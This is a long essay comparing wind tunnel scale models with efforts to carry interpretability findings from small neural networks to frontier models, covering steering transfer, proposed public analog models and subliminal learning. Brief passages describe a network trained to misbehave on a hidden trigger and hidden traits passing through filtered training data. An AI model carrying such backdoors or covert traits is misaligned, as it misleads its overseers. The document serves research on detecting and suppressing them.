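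Even a perfect correlation would not show that a model uses the direction to reach its answer. Agarwal and colleagues tested this in Pythia-410M, the smallest of the models, by removing the direction associated with uncertainty from five of its 24 layers at once. The correlation between that direction and the model's uncertainty fell from 0.27 to 0.07, so the removal worked, but the model's accuracy in matching the ideal uncertainty changed by less than 1%. Removing a random direction instead left the correlation intact and slightly improved the accuracy.

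Agarwal and colleagues concluded that the direction reflects the computation but does not perform it. That fits the result, though the model may also store the same information in other directions that they left in place. The experiment provides little evidence about the larger models, on which nobody has reported the same test. The evidence for the paper's more ambitious claim, that language models organise their updates along this geometry, is therefore correlational.

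Other studies of prediction in language models have mixed results. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* found that models broadly followed ideal updates on biased coins, and that their errors came mainly from poor starting beliefs. The amount of attention had a negligible effect, which fits poorly with an account that gives attention a large role. *LLMs are Bayesian, in Expectation, not in Realization* (2025) reports that transformers systematically break a rule of Bayesian updating. Under that rule, a forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain on Saturday should expect tomorrow's forecast for the same day to be 70% on average, because any predictable change should already be in today's figure.

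### Choosing between kinds of rule

In the first wind tunnels, the network always faced the same kind of problem. *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (Dalal, Misra and Parekh, July 2026) made the kind of rule uncertain as well. Half of its codes on the numbers 0 to 15 were arbitrary, and the other half were shifts, which add the same number to every input and wrap around from 15 to 0.

The first pair gives no evidence about which kind of code it is. The second pair is certain to fit the same shift if the code is a shift, but has only a 1 in 15 chance of fitting if the code is arbitrary. If it fits, the odds become 15 to 1 in favour of a shift, a probability of 94%. A third matching pair multiplies the odds by 14, to 210 to 1, or 99.5%. An ideal predictor's uncertainty about the next output is then 0.056 bits, compared with 3.7 bits if all codes were arbitrary.

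A transformer with 2.8 million parameters came within 0.12 bits of the ideal on average. The error fell to 0.008 bits at 25 million parameters and 0.005 at 152 million. But when Dalal and colleagues represented the numbers with new random symbols in every sequence, with a key at the start, the error was 1.28 bits, and it was still 1.17 bits at 316 million parameters.

A network that had to read the key and then add got 18.6% right, against 6.25% for guessing. Unfamiliar symbols did not explain the difficulty, because a network trained with one fixed set of random symbols had an error of only 0.009 bits. Reading the key did not explain it either, because a separate network learned to do that perfectly. Changing symbols did no harm when the rule involved no arithmetic. For codes that work in both directions, so that if 3 means 9 then 9 means 3, the error was about 0.01 bits with or without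 changing symbols.

Increasing the model's size did not always reduce its error. Dalal and colleagues tested rules that multiply the input by one number and add another. The error was 1.11 bits at 2.8 million parameters and 1.12 at 25 million, although the larger size had cut the error on shifts, a closely related task, by a factor of 15.

A flat trend over this range does not prove that larger networks would fail. The drag coefficient of a sphere is also nearly constant until it drops sharply at the drag crisis. Training can bring sudden changes too. The network that learned shifts made no progress for 80,000 steps and then improved abruptly. Dalal and colleagues had tried longer training and a gradual introduction with shifts, but they tried neither with the multiply-and-add networks.

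They also tested five commercial models, all since superseded, on the codes that work in both directions. The models' uncertainty generally fell as evidence accumulated, but their average errors ranged from 0.55 bits for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 1.07 for GPT-4o-mini, compared with 0.011 for the small transformer. The comparison is unfair to the commercial models because the small transformer had trained on exactly this mixture of codes, while their prompt stated only that the code was one-to-one. A model that followed the prompt and treated every one-to-one code as equally likely would have scored badly.

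For the Claude and Gemini models, Dalal and colleagues also had to estimate uncertainty from 20 sampled answers, which makes a model look more certain than it is. If a model gave 13 answers equal probability, its true uncertainty would be 3.7 bits, but estimates from 20 samples would average about 3.2. That half-bit difference is nearly as large as the error reported for Claude.

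## What justifies carrying a result from small to large

The commercial models predicted the number codes less well than the small transformer did, but they also had different designs and training data, so nobody can say how much of the gap came from size. Applying any result from one scale to another raises the same questions. What did the small test match, and what did it leave out? Does the behaviour change regime between the two scales? Has anyone checked the result at full size? The table gives brief answers for the main cases so far.

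| Small-scale result | Matched | Not matched or left out | Regime change between scales | Check at full size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drag coefficient of a sphere (Göttingen) | Shape | Reynolds number | Yes, the drag crisis | Yes, in Eiffel's faster tests |
| Drag of the Sperry Messenger | Shape, Reynolds number | Stream turbulence, supports | None found | Incomplete flight data |
| Wing pressures on the C-141 | Shape, Mach number | Reynolds number | Yes, in where the air separated | Yes, in flight |
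| Trim of the Space Shuttle | Shape, sometimes Mach and Reynolds numbers | Chemistry of hot air | Yes, air molecules broke apart | Yes, on the first flight |
| Learning rates (maximal update parametrization) | Design apart from width | Later course of training | None found | Yes, at 6.7 billion parameters |
| Best network size for a given computation (2020) | Basic design | Last layer's computation, suitable warmup | No, but errors shrank with size | Yes, with Chinchilla |
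| Induction heads as the source of in-context learning | Basic design | Heads that form later | Possibly, as other heads gain importance | Partly, up to 20 billion parameters |
| Superposition | Storage of rare features | Real features, computation | Unknown | One predicted exponent, up to 70 billion parameters |
| Geometry of Bayesian prediction | Basic design | Data, task | Unknown | Correlations only, except at 410 million parameters |

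In the aircraft cases, engineers could eventually trace each large error to a specific quantity, such as the Reynolds number. For neural networks, there is no obvious limit to the number of factors that a small-scale experiment might leave out.

Matching more quantities does not guarantee a better answer. The helium tunnel nearly matched the Shuttle's Mach and Reynolds numbers, yet it gave a less accurate value for the pitching moment than a heavy-gas tunnel at a quarter of the flight Mach number. Other results hold despite a large mismatch. On most wings, the lift gained per degree of tilt barely changed when the Reynolds number rose twentyfold, so whether a mismatch matters depends on what the engineer wants to predict.

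### Similarity with respect to a behaviour

In *Scale Modeling* (2019), the philosopher Susan Sterrett explains scale models by analogy with geometry. If a child 1.5 metres tall casts a 2-metre shadow, a tree that casts a 12-metre shadow at the same moment must be 9 metres tall, because the two triangles have the same shape and therefore the same ratio of height to shadow. In Sterrett's account, two systems are physically similar with respect to some behaviour if the dimensionless ratios that determine that behaviour have equal values in both.

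This makes similarity objective, regardless of how alike the two systems look. The engineer can also use the ratios to convert a measurement on the scale model into a prediction for the original. Sterrett stresses that the engineer needs only a complete list of the quantities involved, not an equation for the behaviour.

Different behaviours depend on different ratios, so engineers sometimes build several scale models of one structure, perhaps one to study how heat spreads and another to study earthquakes. The ratios can also conflict. A ship's waves depend on the Froude number, V/√(gL), where g is the acceleration due to gravity, while friction on its hull depends on the Reynolds number. A 1/25-scale ship has to move at a fifth of the real ship's speed to match the Froude number, but at 25 times the real speed to match the Reynolds number in the same water. Matching both would take a liquid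 whose ratio of viscosity to density is 1/125 of water's, and no practical liquid comes close.

Sterrett concludes that exact dynamic similarity is generally impossible below full size, though Munk could plan for it with compressed air because only the Reynolds number mattered much at low speed. Engineers usually have to leave some of the ratios unmatched and design the test so that scale effects do not change the behaviour they care about. By this standard, the same small networks could be good models of a large network's loss and poor models of its circuits.

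### The extrapolator's circle

Toxicologists have no dimensionless number that makes a rat equivalent to a human, but they regularly draw conclusions about people from rats. The philosopher Daniel Steel examined how they can do this in *Across the Boundaries* (2008). The cognitive scientist Sean Trott reviews the book and quotes it at length in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*.

One policy, which Steel calls simple induction, is to assume that a result carries over unless there is a known reason why it should not. Its flaw is that the less a researcher knows about the target, the fewer differences they will know of, and the easier the assumption is to make. A more careful researcher would confirm that the same mechanism operates in both cases, but this leads to what Steel calls the extrapolator's circle. For example, to know that rats resemble humans in the ways that matter, the researcher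 seems to need to know already how the process works in humans, which would make studying the rats unnecessary.

Steel's solution is comparative process tracing. The researcher works out the whole mechanism in the animal, then compares it with the target only at the stages where the two are likely to differ. His main example is aflatoxins, poisons made by mould, which cause liver cancer in rats but not in mice. People exposed to aflatoxins also had more liver cancer, but many of them had hepatitis B, which also causes the disease, and a trial on humans would have been unethical.

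Researchers therefore compared how the three species process aflatoxin. The first stage was similar in all three, though faster in mice. In the second stage, mice made the poison very effectively harmless, while rats and humans did not. This showed that the rat was the better guide, without researchers having to trace the whole path from poison to tumour in humans. Aflatoxin also bound to less of the DNA in rats than in human cells, which suggested that the effect in rats was a lower bound for the effect in people. Trott reasonably doubts this last step, because it compared living rats with human cells in a dish.

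Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, explains why a late stage is the best place to compare. If all of the cause's effects must pass through that stage, and its influence reaches that stage in the target, then no earlier difference has blocked the influence. However, Khosrowi argues that the method works better for explaining effects that have already occurred than for predicting new ones. Suppose free bed nets reduced malaria in one region. Whether they will do so in another depends on whether people hang them over beds or fish with them. There is no data on that in a region where nobody has received a net yet.

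### Steel's method applied to the sphere

The drag of a sphere depends on how much pressure the air regains behind it. That depends on where the boundary layer separates, which in turn depends on whether the layer turns turbulent before separating.

Simple induction fails badly here, because the drag coefficient is nearly constant at lower speeds and gives no warning of the fall.

Comparative process tracing does better. The state of the boundary layer is the stage most likely to differ, and it affects drag through a later stage, the position of the separation line. A Göttingen researcher who doubted Eiffel's low figure could have blown smoke past a fast sphere and seen the air leave its surface at about 130 degrees instead of 90. That would have been enough to reject 0.44 for the fast sphere without measuring its drag.

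But this researcher already has a fast sphere and could measure its drag directly, so Khosrowi's objection applies. The Göttingen group explained the effect after Eiffel had reported it, and nobody there had predicted it from slow tests.

A modern engineer with only a slow tunnel could make a rough prediction by studying one stage separately. On a flat plate, the boundary layer usually turns turbulent where the Reynolds number, based on the distance from the front edge, reaches about 500,000. The distance over a sphere's surface from the front to the widest part is πd/4, or 0.785d. In frictionless flow, the air speed along that path rises from zero to 1.5V, with an average of about 0.95V. Using the average speed, the layer would turn turbulent by the widest part of the sphere when

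0.785 × 0.95 × Re = 500,000, or Re ≈ 670,000

Using the top speed instead gives about 420,000. Spheres towed through open air reached the drag crisis at about 375,000, so the estimate is too high but of the right order of magnitude. An engineer could tell from it that a drag coefficient of 0.44 would be wrong at a Reynolds number of a million. The estimate doesn't give the size of the fall in drag, and it ignores how changing pressure along the surface affects the boundary layer.

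*Extrapolation, Analogy, and Comparative Process Tracing* (2022) calls Steel's account the best analysis so far but suggests that some extrapolations may not need process tracing. A wind tunnel test at the right Reynolds number looks like such a case. If the list of ratios to match is complete, the drag coefficient carries over even if the engineer knows nothing about boundary layers. An engineer who cannot match the ratios has to understand the mechanism instead.

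### Five ways in which two networks can match

Researchers have no complete list of ratios for neural networks and only partly understand the mechanisms. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) asks what it would mean for two networks to have the same mechanism, and proposes five respects, or axes, in which a claim about one network might hold for another.

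| Axis | What the networks share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Parts that do the same job | Heads that copy the remaining name in the sentence about John and Mary, in several sizes of Pythia |
| Developmental | The point in training at which the parts appear | Induction heads, which often form after a few billion tokens |
| Positional | The layer, or relative depth, of the parts | Heads for one task that always sit in the middle layers |
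| Relational | The way the parts connect to others | An induction head that relies on a head in an earlier layer |
| Configurational | A geometric arrangement of weights or activity | The circle of weekdays in both Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B |

A claim can hold on one axis and fail on another. In the Qwen2.5 networks, for example, the critical head for names was in the last layer at one size and in the first layer at two others. Trott treats a shared function as the minimum for calling two circuits the same and the other axes as additional evidence. Induction heads are the most promising candidate, because they have a simple job that directly helps predict the next token and they match on four of the five axes.

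Trott tested two of the axes on attention heads that give most of their weight to the previous token. Pythia's developers had trained networks of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, nine times each on the same data from different random starting weights. Trott ran sentences from ten stories through these networks at 16 points in training.

The timing was very regular, but the location was much less so. Strong attention to the preceding token appeared after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens, and one curve fitted to all the networks explained 95% of the variation. Larger networks started slightly earlier, climbed faster and reached a higher peak. In the smallest network, the heads that attend to the preceding token appeared in layer 3 or layer 4 depending on the random start, and their location varied even more between networks of different sizes.

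These networks differ almost only in size and starting weights, so this was an unusually favourable test. Trott chose it for that reason, arguing that if results do not generalise here, they are unlikely to do so anywhere. The largest network is only 29 times the size of the smallest. The study measured where the heads direct attention, but not how this affects the network's predictions. A researcher could still use the result to decide when to look for such heads in a larger Pythia network, but not where to look.

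One objection is that automated tools may soon analyse every new network directly, which would make generalisation unnecessary. Trott replies that researchers would still need a theory to describe how networks differ and make sense of the many separate results. A theory would also help with networks that do not exist yet, which no tool can analyse.

The extrapolator's circle is less of a problem for finished networks than it is for toxicologists, because a developer can look inside its own frontier model and run experiments on it that nobody could run on a person. The small network still saves work by suggesting what to look for, since checking a specific hypothesis is usually much easier than finding one. Outsiders cannot run these checks on a private model, and Khosrowi's problem of prediction still applies to any model that has yet to be built.

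### Small public copies of private models

Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), who all worked at the AI company Martian, argue in *Position* that governments should require any laboratory that releases a frontier model to publish a small "analog" within one to three months. The analog would have 0.5 to 5% as many parameters, a similar architecture and the same training data and objectives. The laboratory would then train it further to imitate the large model. Outside researchers could develop safety methods on the analog, and the laboratory could apply them to the original.

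In wind tunnel terms, the proposal is an attempt to keep the shape the same and change only the size. It would remove several of the differences that make other small networks hard to compare with frontier models, but it depends on the claim that methods found in small networks reliably transfer to much larger ones.

The main evidence comes from steering, in which researchers add a direction to a network's internal activity to make some behaviour more or less likely. Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, moved such directions between networks whose layers have different numbers of dimensions. Every language model has a list of "unembedding" directions, one for each token, which it uses to score possible next tokens. Lee and colleagues took these directions for 100,000 tokens in both networks and fitted a matrix A that maps the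 small network's list onto the large one's as closely as possible. If v is a steering direction in the small network, they then added

αAv

to the activity of the large one, where α sets the strength.

Researchers took steering directions found in Llama 3 networks of 1 billion and 3 billion parameters and applied them to one with 8 billion. They tested seven behaviours, including refusing requests, flattering the user and preferring immediate rewards. One question offered a million dollars today or a billion dollars in a year, and they measured how steering changed the probability of each answer. In most cases, the transferred direction had a similar effect to one found in the 8-billion-parameter network itself. Directions for toxic language also usually transferred between sizes of GPT-2.

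This partly avoids the extrapolator's circle, because researchers need the large network's token directions to fit A but don't need to know how that network represents flattery. They still have to choose a layer and a strength, and they can confirm the effect only by testing the large network.

Upadhyay and colleagues describe these results more strongly than the original paper does. They write that the transferred directions reproduced the full response curves of the 8-billion-parameter network, whereas Lee and colleagues report similar trends in most cases. They also say that the token directions keep almost the same arrangement across sizes. In the larger Llama networks, this was true of the directions used for output but not those used for input, and in Gemma 2 the arrangement differed considerably between sizes. Lee and colleagues compared only networks that came from the same family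 and divided text into tokens in the same way.

Upadhyay and colleagues also cite an experiment by Oozeer and colleagues that carried a result from one model family to another. Researchers had trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen network to misbehave whenever a trigger appeared. A direction that suppressed this behaviour also worked, after conversion, in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen network and a 3-billion-parameter Llama network, where the trigger's success rate fell from nearly 100% to under 5%.

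The transfers between Llama and Qwen networks cover at most an eightfold increase in size, whereas a frontier model would be 20 to 200 times as large as its analog. *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model* (2025) used the same method to move a direction from a specialised network into a somewhat larger target, a general reasoning model with 14 billion parameters, but that is still only about a seventieth of the size of Ling-1T. Steering two networks with the same direction also does not show that they use the same circuits, so successful steering is weak evidence that other kinds of interpretability result would transfer.

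The proposal's supporting theory is less convincing. Upadhyay and colleagues argue that as networks grow, they gradually give each feature its own direction. But in the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, doubling the dimensions only doubled the number of features stored, and Liu and colleagues found that token directions overlapped in language models of up to 70 billion parameters.

The cost estimate also conflicts with the requirement to train the analog on the same data as the frontier model. Upadhyay and colleagues estimate that an 8-billion-parameter analog would cost $92,759, including 5,700 GPU-hours to train it from scratch. At 400 trillion useful operations per second per GPU, that is 8.2 × 10²¹ operations. By the rule C = 6ND, this is enough for about 170 billion tokens, while Chinchilla was already trained on 1.4 trillion in 2022. With identical data, an analog would take about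 0.5 to 5% of the frontier model's training computation, instead of the 0.1% of its cost that they estimate. That may still be affordable, but a cheaper analog trained on less data would be a less faithful copy.

### Small networks as models of a phenomenon

An analog model is meant to represent one particular large model, but many small networks are meant for studying general phenomena. Sterrett notes in *Models of machines and models of phenomena* that engineers use experimental models for both purposes. They predict how a particular machine will perform, and they study general phenomena such as the onset of turbulence. Reynolds, for example, used a tube of dyed water to show how turbulence begins, and the tube was not a copy of any pipe in use.

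A small network can do the same for learning. Whatever researchers prove about it remains true even if large models behave differently, and they can check their explanation more thoroughly than they could in a large model. If the effect also appears in large models, they know what cause to look for, and if it doesn't, they need to explain why.

*Omniscaling to MNIST*, an essay by one of the discoverers of an effect called subliminal learning, makes a practical case for very small tests. MNIST is a standard collection of handwritten digits, and the author could train 256 networks on it in 15 seconds on one GPU. An idea that works both on MNIST and in a language model is less likely to depend on some accidental feature of today's language models.

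The author nevertheless says that this advice rests on a false assumption, that good ideas work at every scale. Some important properties exist only in large systems, and success on MNIST is never enough. A commenter on the essay goes further and argues that simple statistical methods can solve MNIST, so a researcher who insists on it will discard good ideas that need a harder task.

### Subliminal learning in a digit classifier

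In 2025 Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues discovered subliminal learning in large models. They told a language model to love a certain animal, then had it continue lists of numbers. They removed every answer that contained anything except numbers and trained a second copy of the model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the second copy often named the one the first had been told to love.

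To test whether this was a quirk of language models, the team built a version with digit classifiers, which *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) describes in detail. Two small networks, a teacher and a student, start with identical weights. Each has ten outputs for the digits and a few extra "ghost" outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher is trained only to recognise digits, but its ghost outputs also change because they share the earlier layers. The student is then trained to copy the teacher's ghost outputs on images of random noise. Its training includes no digits and none of the teacher's digit outputs. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that, with three ghost outputs, the student still classified more than 50% of real digits correctly, compared with 10% for guessing.

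A calculation for one small training step shows how this can happen. Let the teacher's step be Δ_T, which moves its weights in the direction that most quickly reduces its error on digits. Let J be a matrix that gives the effect of each weight on each ghost output for the noise images. The teacher's ghost outputs change by JΔ_T. When the student takes a small step to copy that change, its weights move by

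Δ_S = ε JᵀJ Δ_T

where ε is a small positive number. Multiplying the two steps together gives

Δ_T · Δ_S = ε |JΔ_T|² ≥ 0

The student's step therefore never points against the teacher's, and it points partly the same way if the ghost outputs changed at all. Since the teacher's step reduced the error on digits, the student's does too. With different starting weights, the student would have a different J, and the product could be negative.

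This argument gives no guarantee for real training, which takes many steps. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) measured the alignment in the digit classifier and found that it stayed weakly positive throughout training and helped cause the effect.

The small experiment is good evidence that subliminal learning does not require language or a large network, but much weaker evidence about how the effect works in language models. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* explains the effect in language models as the student learning to add a fixed direction to its activity. The researchers tested the equivalent in the digit classifier by training only the constants added at each layer. Accuracy stayed near 10%, so their explanation does not cover the small network.

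The effect also occurs under different conditions in language models than in the digit classifier. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, studied open language models using low-rank fine-tuning, which freezes a model's weights and trains a small correction to them. The rank limits how complex the correction can be. The effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights, although doing so works in the digit classifier. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. With the same prompt in training and testing, one Qwen model's answers mentioned wolves up to 50% of the time, compared with 9% before training. When they removed the prompt for testing, the figure never rose above about 13%.

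*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found subliminal learning in eight new fine-tuning tasks, so the effect is not limited to lists of numbers. This finding does not settle how far the effect depends on the training method. The strongest and most consistent results came from OpenAI's models, but Nief and colleagues could not investigate them because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

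The match between small and large models is closer for the training failures that Wortsman and colleagues produced than for subliminal learning. In the training failures, the same internal quantity grew at both scales and the same remedy worked. Researchers have reproduced the outcome of subliminal learning in small models but have not shown that it has the same cause as in large ones.

Teacher and student appear to need very similar starting weights for hidden traits to pass between them. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that otherwise the student will not connect the same patterns in the data with the same preferences. A small network cannot have the same starting weights as a large one, so a small analog model trained to imitate a frontier model may not pick up its hidden traits in this way, and could lack the problem that outsiders hope to find.

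### Where the analogy with wind tunnels fails

Known equations govern the motion of air, and engineers can usually describe a flow with a few ratios. Researchers have no comparable equations that predict the behaviour of a trained language model from its size and data. By Sterrett's account, a complete list of the relevant quantities would be enough to justify carrying a result from small to large without such equations, but researchers don't have that list either.

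Even a complete list of the relevant quantities might not help much. Dimensional analysis reduces the sphere's five quantities to two ratios only because those quantities have units. The numbers of parameters, layers, tokens and training steps are already dimensionless, so Buckingham's theorem removes none of them. Any similarity rule has to come from an analysis of training, as maximal update parametrization does.

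A scale model keeps the aircraft's shape, but networks of different sizes often also differ in design, data and training method. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a paper on using language models in psychology, warns that because of these differences, findings about GPT-4 do not automatically hold for Llama or Claude. When a result fails to carry over between such models, researchers may not be able to tell whether size was responsible. Model families such as Pythia avoid much of this problem, but their largest models are far smaller than a frontier model.

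One reply is that engineers also used scale models before they had a complete theory. Sterrett's *Physically Similar Systems* traces the idea of similar systems back to Newton and describes how nineteenth-century engineers, including Froude, used it before physicists gave it a general form in 1914. The US Navy had a basin for testing model ships by 1896. Engineers were still debating whether such methods were valid around the 1930s, when the US government's river laboratory was new. The laboratory's 40-acre model of the Mississippi basin later produced predictions during the Missouri River flood of 1952.

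This is a fair answer to anyone who would reject small experiments until a full theory exists. But early engineers had advantages that most interpretability researchers lack. They knew which ratio to match for a ship's waves, even without a general theory, and they could compare their predictions with real ships and rivers. At Göttingen in 1912, Föppl knew Reynolds's work but had no measurements of his own at higher speeds, and he mistook a correct figure for a misprint. Outside researchers are in a similar position with private frontier models. The companies that own the models can run the full-size test, as Hoffmann and colleagues did when they trained Chinchilla to check their scaling law.
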